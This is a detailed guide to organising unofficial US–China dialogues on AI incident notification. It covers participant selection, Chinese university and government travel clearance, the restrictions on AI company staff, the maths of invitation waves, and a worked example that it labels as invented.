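The critics are right that selection gives Beijing an advantage, and the drift towards sympathetic guests makes it larger. But that isn't reason enough for Americans to stay away. People whom the Chinese government trusts can take a message home, and what they feel free to say is evidence of what the government will tolerate. Americans shouldn't, however, treat their views as representative of Chinese opinion.

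The convener also chooses the American participants. A delegation that includes longtime critics of Beijing is harder for the hosts to charm, and harder for anyone in Washington to dismiss as captured by Beijing. Founders Pledge recommends debriefing participants after a meeting to compare notes on which claims might be false or exaggerated. It also advises funders to choose organisers who are not easily fooled. A debriefing will work much better if at least one participant is inclined to disbelieve the hosts.

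A debriefing may catch a false claim about a Chinese laboratory, but it is unlikely to reveal that a participant has gradually become reluctant to annoy the hosts. To check for this, someone outside the dialogue could compare what the regular American participants published before and after joining. A change of opinion doesn't prove that Beijing has cultivated them, because they may have learned something, but they should be able to say what they learned.

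### Widening the list

The simplest remedy is to stop relying on past participants for names. A convener can ask people who have never attended, preferably including some who dislike the idea, to suggest two candidates each. On the American side, a former staff member of a congressional committee hostile to China would be a good person to ask. "Whose objections would worry you most?" is a better question than "Who would be interested?", because the second would again produce the names of supporters.

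The convener can then check how far the candidates' published views differ. Someone outside the organising team should read what each person has written and record their position on a few questions. The result for 12 imaginary American candidates might look like this:

| Question | Yes | No | No published view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the United States keep its limits on chip sales to China? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
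| Would China honour an agreement to report AI incidents? | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Could AI escape human control within ten years? | 11 | 0 | 1 |

This list is balanced on chips, the argument most people in Washington would notice, but it is badly lopsided on the two questions that matter most to an incident channel. Replacing two or three people would help. Many engineers and former officials never publish, so the convener should ask unpublished candidates for their views.

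Including both Republicans and Democrats protects the dialogue when the presidency passes from one party to the other, but a Republican and a Democrat who served in the same embassy may agree about almost everything. It is better to choose people whom different parts of each party trust. Each country's group should also include at least two people who distrust the other side, because a single one can easily become a token whom the others humour.

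Some doubters will come only if the subject affects them. Çuhadar and Gültekin Punsmann found that business projects between Turks and Armenians could attract mainstream participants who hoped to make money, though much of that enthusiasm led nowhere when official efforts to open the border faltered. A hawk with no interest in building trust might similarly attend a session on stopping criminals from using AI to attack hospitals. The convener should expect to lose that person if the agenda returns to building trust.

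Others will never attend, perhaps because a photograph with Chinese officials would end their career. The convener can still visit them beforehand, ask for their three strongest objections and raise these at the meeting without saying whose they are. The convener should then tell them how the other side answered, including where the answer was poor. This takes time. One Jordanian participant told Kaye of briefing as many as fifty officials about unofficial talks. But if a hawkish senator's adviser has already heard the answer to the false-warning problem, the proposal is less likely to be rejected when it is first presented.

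## Obtaining Chinese approval for participants to attend

Staff of Chinese public universities need clearance, meaning permission from their employer and sometimes from the government, before they can collect a passport or apply for a visa. A professor who wants to attend a dialogue in Washington may therefore be unable to come. Clearance usually takes two to four months, and the people who get it may not be the ones the convener most wanted.

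### Official and private travel

Chinese universities distinguish between official travel (因公出国), where the university sends someone abroad for work, and private travel (因私出国), such as holidays and family visits. A professor who attends a dialogue as a professor is on official travel, even if the American host pays for everything.

A convener should never suggest that a participant come "as a tourist", even though private travel looks quicker. Changzhou University asks its staff for only a week's notice of private trips, but expects them to pay for the trips themselves and normally to take them in the holidays. Guangzhou University told its staff in 2024 that it would not, in principle, accept private applications to attend academic conferences in their university role. Nankai University in Tianjin suspends the travel applications of people who use a private passport for official work without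 permission.

Ministries used to take a long time to approve academics' trips, according to the British Council. In 2016 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government told universities to manage academic trips separately from officials' trips. Beijing Forestry University wrote this guidance into its own rules that December. The number of academic trips, the size of the group and the length of stay now depend on what the work requires, and these trips don't count towards the quota for state employees. The guidance still applies. Beijing Normal University cites it in an April 2026 guide for staff, and the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology based new rules partly on Shanghai's version in March 2025.

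Other official trips, which universities call administrative, have strict limits. Nankai allows five days for a visit to one country, eight for two and ten for three, including the days the traveller leaves and re-enters China. Most groups are limited to five members. A two-day dialogue in Washington barely fits into five days, with no time to recover from the flight.

It is unclear whether an unofficial dialogue counts as academic or administrative travel. Universities count research, academic visits and important academic conferences as academic, and general exchanges between institutions as administrative. A meeting to compare tests for deceptive AI models would probably be academic, but one to draft advice for the US and Chinese governments might not be. Beijing Normal University applies the stricter rules to a trip that mixes both kinds of work. The convener can ask the participant to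 check with the university's international office before anyone writes the invitation.

### From the invitation to the report

A university's approval process can start before a participant is invited. Nanjing Agricultural University collects its staff's travel plans for the coming year at the end of November and in principle turns down unlisted trips. Beijing Forestry University accepts an unplanned academic trip if the professor explains in writing why it is necessary. Telling likely participants about a June meeting by early November, even if the agenda is still vague, would give them time to include it in their plans.

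The professor then needs an invitation letter that gives the dates, the purpose, the activities and who will pay. Beihang University's institute in Hangzhou accepts only letters sent from the destination country, so it would reject one sent from an American think tank's Beijing office. Beijing Normal University forbids letters arranged through intermediaries and expects the inviter's rank to suit the traveller's. Lanzhou University also expects the two to be of roughly equal rank. The think tank's president should therefore sign the letter to a dean, even if a junior programme officer organised the dialogue.

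Each participant should normally get a separate invitation letter. Nankai University lets its staff join another institution's delegation only if the organiser is a central government or Party body, or a subordinate of one with the power to approve foreign visits. A Chinese partner that recruits participants from several universities may therefore not be allowed to lead them abroad as a group.

Next, the university posts the details of the trip internally for five working days so that colleagues can object. At Nankai, these include the invitation letter, the traveller's name, the itinerary, the budget and a description of the host. This is awkward for a convener who has promised to keep participants' names secret. Nankai exempts matters that must stay confidential, but a private promise may not qualify, so the letter shouldn't name the other guests.

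An ordinary professor at Nankai University needs approval for a trip from the department, its Party committee and the university leader in charge of foreign affairs. For the head of a school, the university's Party secretary makes the final decision. Nankai refers trips that involve important sensitive issues to higher authorities, and it examines hosts with a "special or complex background" more closely. A meeting about AI incidents with former American security officials could easily fit both descriptions.

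Nanjing Agricultural University also carries out a political review (政审), which takes about seven working days. Tsinghua staff with access to state secrets must sign a secrecy pledge before they leave and complete a record of the visit when they return, according to the university's *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请（90天（不含）以下）*.

Some universities can approve trips themselves, while others send applications to the local government. In Nanjing, the provincial foreign affairs office takes five to seven working days to issue the task approval (任务批件), the document that authorises the trip. A professor can then get an official passport. Beijing Normal University staff can't apply for an official passport until their trip is approved, and the passport then takes about seven working days. Nankai University's international office keeps most official passports between trips.

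Getting the visa is often the slowest step. Beijing Normal University estimates two to four weeks for most countries, but advises staff to allow eight weeks if they need an interview for an American visa or fingerprinting for a European one, and ten at busy times. Posting, approval and the passport take another 19 to 22 working days. A first visit to the United States therefore takes 12 to 14 weeks to arrange, although the university's guide gives two months as the minimum notice. A professor who already holds a valid American visa can save most of that time.

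Nanjing Agricultural University's steps before the visa add up to 31 to 37 working days, and public holidays lengthen them.

After the meeting, Nankai and Tsinghua require travellers to return their passports within seven days. Shanghai International Studies University's *上海外国语大学教职员工因公出国（境）OA申请指南* gives travellers two weeks to upload a report. Beijing Forestry University allows 20 days and Nankai allows 30. Nankai also posts the report internally and requires the department to interview the traveller. A convener can make the report easier to write by giving everyone a short, neutral summary on the last afternoon, so that professors don't have to decide alone which parts of a private conversation to write down for colleagues to read.

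### Officials, retired people and state laboratories

The 2016 guidance was meant for academics and researchers, so serving officials can't use the academic category. They have to stay within the limits on trip length, group size and number of trips for state employees. A three-day retreat after a long flight may be impossible for an official even when a professor in the same city could stay for a week.

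Many professors are also administrators. Nankai and Beijing Forestry University treat scholars in leadership posts as academics when they travel for academic work, but Beijing Normal University still applies the numerical limits to anyone at or above the rank of deputy division head. The dean with the best access may therefore have less freedom to travel than a colleague without a leadership post.

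Retired people don't fit easily into the approval system. Nankai University in principle doesn't arrange official travel for them, though it may let those it has rehired for teaching or research make academic trips. Under a rule like this, a retired diplomat with such a university post could attend a research meeting but not a general exchange. A retired diplomat without one probably has to ask their former ministry for approval, and the Chinese partner should find out which office decides.

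Age can be an obstacle too. Tsinghua University asks travellers aged 65 or over for a health certificate, and those aged 70 or over for insurance and details of a companion as well. It generally doesn't send anyone aged 75 or over on official travel unless their department explains why the trip is necessary. Many of the eminent scientists a convener would like to invite are about that age.

The 2016 guidance covers research staff, so it probably benefits researchers at state laboratories too, though it may not benefit their managers. Beijing Normal University, for example, won't let administrators travel as academics even when they attend the same event. Laboratory staff are also more likely to work in a field the government considers sensitive. If the best candidate runs safety tests at a state laboratory, it is sensible to look for a university researcher who does similar work before sending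 any letters.

### Staff of private AI companies

Engineers at private companies used to travel more freely than professors, but in March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at America's request.

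This was an informal restriction, which GZERO Media (2025) described as a series of warnings from officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai. People who did travel had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

By 2026, the warnings had become a permission system for some people. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) went further, saying that Beijing had reportedly "prevented" senior engineers from travelling. The difference matters to a convener because an employer can at least apply for permission when the rule is an approval requirement.

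On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the controls to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now needed approval even for short trips. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg added that the measures were not a general ban and that it was unclear whether they covered the families of everyone already under restriction. Officials planned to add more people over time. InternetUA, summarizing the same report, wrote that part of the officials' concern came from Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing forced Meta to undo. In March, China had reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country, according to CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls.

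A new national regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) found that it was a short measure aimed at the most urgent problems, although AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) called the restrictions "sweeping". The Chinese version of Song and Guan's analysis notes that the regulation created no general requirement to get approval before leaving. The older rules still determine what paperwork a professor needs.

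Three articles do affect dialogues, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Anyone who issues an invitation letter is responsible for its truth, which is another reason not to disguise a policy dialogue as a computer science workshop. The commerce ministry and other departments may bar someone from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that could threaten industrial or technological security. The authorities need not tell the person why if national security is involved.

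An engineer who explained an unpublished safety test to Americans might worry about breaking the rule on exporting technology, even if that rule was never meant for safety research. Restricting the agenda to published work therefore protects the engineer as well as the employer's secrets.

In late 2026, a well-known engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek probably needs government permission to attend a dialogue abroad, while a less prominent colleague may need only the employer's. There is no public list of the people under restriction. The controls do not seem to have cut off all contact, since Alibaba's Liu Dapeng was named as a participant in the Singapore exchange on safety research in May 2026, the same month as Bloomberg's first report.

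### How often approval fails

Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese participants who missed a dialogue because an application failed. The best-known survey of research conditions, by Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex, covers more than 500 scholars who study China, so it provides little evidence about Chinese experts trying to travel abroad.

Two conferences held by CSIS and Peking University in 2023 give a rough idea of how location affects Chinese attendance. Seventeen Chinese scholars attended the first in Beijing in July, and 12 attended the second in Washington in October. The Washington trip was probably easier to arrange than most, since Kennedy (2024) thanked the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry in *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* for handling visa applications quickly.

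There isn't enough evidence to blame clearance for all five absences. Kennedy gives no reasons for them, and eight American scholars also attended only the meeting in their own country, although no Party committee had to approve their travel. Teaching and family commitments could explain many of the absences. Still, one of the five was Lei Shaohua, who wrote an essay on AI governance for the report. In a dialogue with only two specialists on that subject, losing one would have mattered much more than the figure of five absences out of 17 suggests.

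Kennedy and Yu Tiejun of Peking University considered both governments' "securitization of everything" the main obstacle to lasting scholarly ties.

Older evidence is less encouraging. In a 2019 study that drew on interviews with American think-tank researchers, the Hoover Institution reported that some long-running Track II dialogues had shrunk or stopped, and that Chinese scholars could generally make only one foreign trip a year. Some institutions held scholars' passports to make personal travel harder. The one-trip limit is hard to reconcile with the 2016 guidance, which bases the number of trips on what the work requires. Think tanks may have followed different rules, or universities may have been more cautious than the guidance required. A convener planning two foreign meetings a year should ask each participant which limit their employer applies.

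More recently, USCET's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that promotes educational exchange, described the climate as "more structured and uneven". Chinese leaders publicly support exchange, but institutions are more careful about who takes part and on what terms.

### What clearance does to the list

The approval procedure affects who attends even if officials reject no one. A senior scholar of US–China relations has travelled many times, holds a visa and works for a dean who knows what a Track II dialogue is. A young engineer who tests models may have none of these advantages, so if both start their applications on the same day, the scholar is more likely to reach Washington in time.

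The convener may hardly notice when the approval process changes a delegation. For example, a Chinese partner might propose eight people, including two who test AI models and an economist who has written angrily about American export controls. The economist and one of the testers don't come, and the partner replaces one of them with an agreeable professor of international relations. The delegation still looks respectable, but only one member can discuss testing, and nobody will tell the Americans why a Chinese company might ignore their warnings.

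It helps to keep a list of the people first proposed for each round and compare it with who attended. One round proves very little, but if engineers or critics drop out every time and foreign policy scholars never do, the approval process is probably shaping the discussion.

Withdrawals are hard to interpret. If a participant cancels three weeks before a meeting "for personal reasons", the government may have decided to show its displeasure about new chip controls, the American consulate may have had no visa interview slots, or the participant's mother may be ill. The participant may not know the reason either, if the university never answered the travel application.

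A few clues can help a convener tell whether a Chinese participant's absence is a political signal from Beijing or a paperwork problem. It is probably a paperwork problem if the university had issued the task approval and only the visa was missing, or if the participant suggests joining by video. A political cause is more likely when people from several unrelated institutions withdraw in the same week, or when one kind of participant is missing from round after round, as happened with China's missile officers in the nuclear dialogue in 2019. It is better to ask the Chinese partner privately than to complain, because an angry letter could embarrass someone who spent two months trying to get permission.

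Approval can also affect what participants say after they arrive. Before a trip, Nankai's departments must give travellers pre-departure education and have them sign documents about it. Tsinghua requires safety training. Neither university has published guidance on what to say about AI, and much of the training may cover ordinary travel risks such as theft and lost passports. But someone who has just signed a promise to protect the national interest, and who must report on the trip within a month, has good reason to be careful. The Hoover Institution study noted a decline in candour at the dialogues that did take place, though it can't show how much of this came from the approval procedure.

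Conveners shouldn't ask participants what instructions they received, because an honest answer could get them into trouble. Conveners can instead ask which subjects a participant would rather not lead, and give those to someone else.

### Working back from the meeting

The timetable below is for a two-day meeting in Washington. It combines Nanjing Agricultural University's steps before the visa with Beijing Normal University's advice on American visas, and adds a few weeks for applications returned for correction.

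| Time | What the convener and participants should do |
|---|---|
| Early November of the year before | Tell likely participants about the meeting so that they can add it to their annual travel plans |
| 26 weeks before | Fix the dates and the city, and ask the Chinese partner who may need special permission |
| 20 weeks before | Send signed invitation letters to participants and alternates |
| 20 to 12 weeks before | Participants go through posting, review and approval, then get their passports |
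| 12 to 2 weeks before | Participants attend visa interviews and wait for their visas |
| 4 weeks before | Find out who still has no visa and decide which fallback to use |
| Last day of the meeting | Give participants a neutral summary for their reports |

Starting much earlier doesn't always help. Tsinghua University staff, for example, must file a plan before they apply for a trip, and under the university's *教职工短期因公出国（境）计划报备（90天（不含）以下）*, they are to file it within the six months before they travel.

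Changing a dialogue's dates can force Chinese participants to seek approval again. Beijing Normal University voids a professor's approval if their schedule changes before departure, and the professor has to reapply. Nankai is more flexible about postponing a trip of the same length but requires a new application for an extra city or country. An American speaker's scheduling conflict is therefore rarely a good enough reason to move a dialogue by a week.

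### Alternates and other fallbacks

An alternate, who would take a participant's place if needed, has to apply at the same time as the participant. A professor who has no visa and first hears of the meeting four weeks beforehand has almost no chance of reaching Washington in time. But it is unfair to put someone through three months of paperwork and then turn them away, and Nankai tells its staff not to cancel approved trips casually. The convener can avoid both problems by inviting alternates to attend in any case, perhaps for a technical session, and paying for an extra hotel room or two.

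Meeting in China spares the Chinese participants most of this procedure but moves some of the work to the host. The Hoover study found that Chinese institutions needed central approval for the topics and the foreign guests before they could hold a dialogue. At Tsinghua University, once a conference has approval, the host department requests invitation letters for foreign participants one to three months before they arrive. It must identify any guest who works for a nongovernmental organisation, as most American think-tank staff do.

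Meeting in China is harder for the Americans. The CFR, an American think tank, counted 89 direct flights a week between the United States and China, down from 340 before the pandemic, and warned that China's new anti-espionage law defines state secrets broadly. Some American companies won't let their engineers go, and serving US officials need permission from their own agencies. If every round is in China, the dialogue will gradually lose the Americans whose employers are most nervous about these trips.

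Meeting in a third country such as Singapore spares Chinese participants the American visa interview. Attending may also be easier for company staff, since the warnings of 2025 were mainly about the United States. Participants still need approval, however. For example, a Beijing Normal University professor on an official passport must have an exit certificate to leave for a country that doesn't require a visa, and should request it at least a week ahead. The convener also has to pay for everyone to fly there.

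Holding the dialogue in Hong Kong is a compromise. Nankai asks for 30 days' notice for a visit there, compared with 45 for a foreign country. But Chinese participants still need approval and a special permit, and the more cautious American employers may see little difference between Hong Kong and Beijing.

Remote attendance is the cheapest fallback and can allow a technical session to go ahead at short notice. CSIS began two Track II dialogues with Chinese counterparts early in the pandemic, one of them on science and technology, and still holds them throughout the year, according to its *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*. But even a video call may need permission. Tsinghua University's student travel application form also covers online meetings, and a professor should check whether staff face a similar requirement.

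Someone who joins by video also misses the dinners, and neither they nor the people in the room can know who else is listening. In winter, nine in the morning in Beijing is eight in the evening in Washington, so someone is likely to be tired. Joining by video works best for a specific task. For example, an engineer in Shanghai who couldn't get a visa can spend an hour explaining how the laboratory decides that a test result is serious enough to report, and the group can send further questions the next day.

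## Building an invitation list: a worked example

Suppose a convener plans a two-day dialogue in Singapore to test ideas for how the United States and China should notify each other of serious AI incidents. There are 22 seats: nine for Americans, nine for Chinese and four for people from other countries. Nobody has to sign a public statement. The dialogue and its participants are invented.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Participants in the invented dialogue will therefore work through the first 24 hours of several imaginary incidents and discuss who should call whom, and when.

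### From functions to seats

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS told Lim and Kok that the alert system should have designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergency communication. To choose contacts, the group needs people who know which office in each government would act. To classify incidents, it needs people who have responded to them and people who have tested models. To write the emergency procedures, it needs people who have communicated with a foreign government in a crisis. In 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

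At least one of the crisis specialists on each side should come from the armed forces, because a serious AI incident might involve military crisis communications as well as the AI channel. The two governments agreed in September to set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

This is the convener's invented first draft. "University A" is a large Chinese university that also houses the convener's local partner.

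| Function | American participants | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to incidents | Security manager who left an AI company eight months ago; investigator of breaches at a cloud company | Security engineer at an AI company; specialist in network emergencies at a technical university |
| Testing models | Researcher at an independent testing group; university researcher who studies deceptive models | Safety tester at a state laboratory; computer scientist at University A |
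| Communicating in a crisis | Retired officer who staffed a military hotline; former diplomat who managed embassy emergencies | Retired officer who handled contacts with the US military; retired diplomat whom University A has rehired |
| Knowing their own government | Former National Security Council official from a Democratic administration; former Treasury official from a Republican one; think-tank scholar who follows AI rules in both countries | Economist who advises the commerce ministry; legal scholar at University A who commented on draft reporting rules; scholar of US–China relations at University A |

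Each function has at least two people on each side, so one absence won't leave a delegation without anyone who has tested a model. This makes the group rather large. In To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy*, Peter Jones, who runs the Ottawa Dialogue, suggests about six people a side, with a maximum of eight, and meetings of three or four days. SNF Paideia's *Prepare to Dialogue* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania guide, puts the limit for an intensive whole-group conversation at eight to ten people.

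The 22 people should spend most of their two days in four smaller groups. Among the 18 Americans and Chinese, each group has one person who has responded to incidents, one who has tested models, one who has handled a crisis, and one or two who know a government well. The four people from other countries each chair a group: a former ambassador from Singapore, a Brazilian who led a national computer emergency team, a Kenyan who tests AI models, and a Swiss specialist in crisis hotlines. A two-country dialogue would normally need only one or two outsiders, but this one has four because a chair from either delegation would find it harder to stop a compatriot who talks too much.

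### Checking the whole list

The group's standing is adequate because the retired officers and diplomats are senior enough for the other side to take them seriously. A Nobel laureate would add little to a meeting that publishes nothing.

To test access, the convener asks everyone to name an official who would want to hear the results. The former Treasury official still talks to people on Bessent's staff, and the economist can brief the commerce ministry, so each side can reach the economic officials who now run the talks. The former National Security Council official can name only people who left with the last administration. That person stays on the list because they know how the White House handles a warning, but the convener should not count on them to deliver a message.

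The company engineer and the laboratory tester will have to stick to published work, which limits how candid they can be even though nobody on the list is a serving official. The convener therefore gives them an imaginary model to discuss, so that they can explain what they would do without revealing what their employers have done.

The list has too narrow a range of opinion, mainly on the American side. Eight of the nine Americans think China would probably report a serious incident honestly. Only the former Treasury official doubts it, and the others could easily listen politely and ignore the objection. The Chinese side does better, because both the economist and the company engineer suspect that the US government would use incident reports to find out what Chinese laboratories can do.

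The list also fails on dependence, because four of the nine Chinese invitees need University A's permission to travel. The nine Americans each have a different current or former employer.

### Two swaps and their costs

To restore the range of opinion, the convener replaces the American think-tank scholar with a former congressional aide who worked on export controls and expects China to cheat. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) advises conveners to find out whether someone will follow the rules before inviting them, and Jones is happy to include deep sceptics as long as they think it is time to try. The aide meets both conditions and has told the convener that a warning channel "might be worth having if it's cheap to ignore".

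With the swap, the American side loses its only reader of Chinese regulations. If the Chinese legal scholar describes a reporting rule too generously, no American will notice. The convener can pay the think-tank scholar to write a short briefing on the rules, but the scholar won't be there to object during the discussion. The aide may also make the Chinese partner nervous, who might respond by proposing more cautious people.

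To reduce dependence on University A, the convener replaces that university's legal scholar with one from a provincial university. Three of the nine Chinese participants now need University A's permission instead of four. But the original scholar had commented on the draft reporting rules and knew the people writing them, whereas the replacement has only read the published version. The provincial university has never sent anyone to a Track II dialogue, so its approval may take longer. The partner may also be offended that a colleague has lost a seat.

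The second swap looks like a bad bargain if the convener thinks only about the discussion. It looks better after some arithmetic.

### How many people to invite

Suppose 70% of Chinese invitees accept and 75% of those who accept get clearance. Both rates are invented because nobody publishes real ones. Each invitee then has a 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% chance of participating.

To fill nine seats, a convener might divide 9 by 0.525, get 17.1 and send 17 invitations. On average these would produce 8.9 participants, which sounds close enough. But the actual number will often be seven or eight. If each person's result is independent of everyone else's, the probability that exactly *k* out of *n* invitees come is

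C(*n*, *k*) × 0.525^*k* × 0.475^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding up the results for nine or more participants gives only a 58% chance that 17 invitations will fill the nine seats. The convener needs 22 invitations for a 90% chance. If the Americans accept at the same rate and need no clearance, 16 invitations are enough for them.

Sending all 22 Chinese invitations at once creates the opposite problem. There is about an 81% chance that more than nine people will come, and a 51% chance of 12 or more. The convener would then have to find more money and places, or turn away people who had spent months on paperwork.

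Inviting people in waves reduces this problem, because they usually say yes or no within a few weeks, long before they know whether they have clearance. The convener can keep approaching people until 14 have accepted, which takes 20 approaches on average.

| Invented plan for nine Chinese seats | Average number who can come | Chance of at least 9 | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 invitations at once | 8.9 | 58% | 10% |
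| 22 invitations at once | 11.6 | 90% | 51% |
| Waves until 14 people accept | 10.5 | 89% | 28% |

Inviting people in waves fills the nine seats almost as reliably as sending all 22 invitations at once, with much less risk of having too many participants. The clearance rate is still uncertain, though. If it were 60% instead of 75%, the chance of filling nine seats from 14 acceptances would fall from 89% to 49%. Conveners should use the rates from their earlier meetings, and those running a first meeting should try both a pessimistic and an optimistic rate.

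The five extra people are alternates, and they should be chosen for the functions they can fill. Nine scholars of US–China relations would fill the nine seats but leave the meeting without people for the other functions. If two model testers have accepted, the chance that neither gets clearance is 1 in 16. With three, the chance that none does falls to 1 in 64. The 14 should therefore include three people for each of the first three functions in the table and five who know the Chinese government.

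Because alternates will attend at least one session even if nobody drops out, the convener should budget for three extra hotel rooms. More than three alternates will turn up only about one time in ten.

### The order of invitations

Jones starts with one or two people he trusts on each side and chooses the others with their help. The convener of the invented dialogue begins the same way, with the retired Chinese diplomat and the former American diplomat, who will lead the delegations. Leaders tend to suggest their friends, so the convener lets each propose at most half of the names for their side and finds the rest elsewhere.

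The organisers should start approaching candidates informally 26 weeks before the meeting. They should first approach 14 Chinese candidates, including the leader, of whom about ten will probably accept. This first group should include the security engineer, the laboratory tester and their possible alternates, because they are the hardest to replace. A scholar of US–China relations can be invited later.

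The convener approaches the most sceptical people on both sides in the same week. The congressional aide may agree to come only if the Chinese side includes a real critic, and the Chinese economist may set the same condition for the American side. Telling each that the other has been invited is better than promising that the other will attend.

Three weeks later, the convener counts the acceptances by function and starts a second wave of approaches. If ten people have accepted but only one can test models, most of the new approaches should go to testers, even if a famous diplomat has just become available. About six more approaches should bring the number of acceptances to 14. The convener then sends formal letters to all 14 at the 20-week mark.

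The convener can send most American invitations after learning which Chinese specialists are interested. Inviting an American expert on military hotlines is pointless if no Chinese officer will come. The former AI company manager should be invited earlier, because a lawyer may need time to check what an old confidentiality agreement allows. Among the third-country participants, the convener should secure the Singaporean chair first and can invite the others once the two delegations are mostly settled.

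People who study AI in both countries receive many such invitations. Burgess and Burgess describe participants who burn out after saying the same things to the same people at meeting after meeting. Organizers will probably do better by telling an invitee "we need you to explain how your team would decide whether to wake a minister" than by promising a frank exchange of views.

### When one refusal stops several people

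The 89% figure assumes that 14 separate offices make 14 separate decisions. Four of the nine Chinese participants in the first draft worked at University A. If the alternates came from the same institutions in the same proportions, about six of the 14 people who accepted would work there.

Suppose the university's leaders decide on all six together, again with a 75% chance of saying yes. If they say no, only eight people are left, which is too few to fill nine seats even if all eight get clearance. If they say yes, the convener needs only three of the other eight, which is almost certain. The chance of filling the nine seats therefore falls from 89% to about 75%, even though each person is as likely to come as before and the average number who can come is still 10.5.

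More alternates from University A would not help, because a refusal would still leave only eight people. Adding two alternates from other institutions would raise the chance of filling the seats to about 81%. Keeping the total at 14 acceptances but limiting University A to three of them would raise it to 84%.

The second swap loses the legal scholar's valuable contacts among the people drafting the rules, but it means the delegation could still attend if one cautious university leader refused to let staff go. The convener should also check for less obvious connections. For example, two institutes with different names may report to the same ministry, and the retired officers may both need permission from the same military office.

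A quarrel between the governments could stop a whole delegation from attending. In late November, analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American limits on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could all test the improvement in relations. If there is a 10% chance that Beijing responds to such a quarrel by keeping its whole delegation at home, no list can have more than a 90% chance of success, however many people are invited.

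### Losing four people in the last week

A week before the hypothetical meeting, four of the nine Chinese participants withdraw. The convener has three options, and the right one depends mostly on who is left and why the others withdrew.

**Shrinking both delegations** is usually best if the remaining five still cover all four functions. Jones considers five or six people a side normal, and the smaller meeting may produce a better conversation. The convener could ask the Americans whose counterparts have withdrawn to attend only the sessions where they are most needed. Dropping the congressional aide to make a depleted Chinese delegation comfortable would be a mistake, because it would leave the American side with a single doubter again.

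But the remaining five may not cover every function. Of the 126 ways to lose four people out of nine, 66 leave the Chinese side with nobody for at least one function. A tester who withdrew because of a missing travel document may still be able to join by video for a morning, which would fill the gap.

Only people who already have clearance can replace a participant at a week's notice. The 14 acceptances produce one or two spare people on average, and four only about one time in ten. The Chinese partner might instead offer someone from the embassy in Singapore, a serving official who has seen none of the preparation and may make the other Chinese participants more careful. Leaving the place empty is better, unless the missing person was the only one who could explain how the Chinese government would handle a warning.

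If four Americans withdraw, they are much easier to replace. A retired officer or an independent researcher with a valid passport can often fly to Singapore within a few days, so the convener should keep a short list of Americans who have agreed to be invited at short notice.

Postponing makes sense when the meeting can no longer serve its purpose, for example if nobody on the Chinese side knows which office would receive an alert. It may also be necessary when people from several unrelated institutions withdraw within a day or two of a new chip restriction. The five who remain may then also be under pressure to cancel, and the convener should ask the partner privately whether attending would get those five into trouble.

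Postponing the meeting does more harm than losing the hotel deposit. Some travel approvals will lapse, and the people who distrusted the other side will feel that they were right. Burgess and Burgess note that governments sometimes refuse visas to prevent a meeting. If the convener postpones whenever four people drop out, a government can easily block the meeting by refusing four visas. Burgess and Burgess also warn that an unfinished project can leave people sceptical about the next one.

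If the convener postpones, it helps to agree on a new date with both leaders before telling everyone else, and to use some of the original two days for a smaller meeting. The American and Chinese responders could spend two hours on a video call comparing what each would want to know in the first alert. The call would cover only a small part of the planned dialogue, but the leaders could still take a one-page answer to their governments.

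## Keeping, replacing and reviewing participants between rounds

After a first meeting, a convener knows things about the participants that interviews would not have revealed. For example, an engineer may have explained a difficult test in five minutes, while a retired general gave long answers to every question. The convener has to decide which participants to invite again and how many seats to give to newcomers.

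### What regulars learn, and what goes stale

People who keep coming sometimes change their minds over several meetings. In 1981, Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, joined the Dartmouth Conference, a long series of unofficial US-Soviet meetings. The Soviet participants then insisted that their country's invasion of Afghanistan had nothing to do with the failure of SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty. The Americans replied that no US government could get the treaty ratified once the public had stopped trusting Moscow. By 1983 or 1984, Saunders recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* (1992), some of the same Soviets had begun to accept the connection.

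Regulars also learn how freely each person can speak. Suppose a Chinese professor talks openly about incident reporting at four meetings and gives a two-sentence official answer at the fifth. A newcomer will probably think the professor is dull, but someone who attended the earlier meetings will wonder whether the Chinese government has just made a decision, and will know not to press the professor in front of everyone.

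A group that has already argued about its terms can also start faster. Saunders's Soviet co-chair, Yevgeny Primakov, wanted each meeting to begin exactly where the last one had stopped, which only works if enough participants remember where that was.

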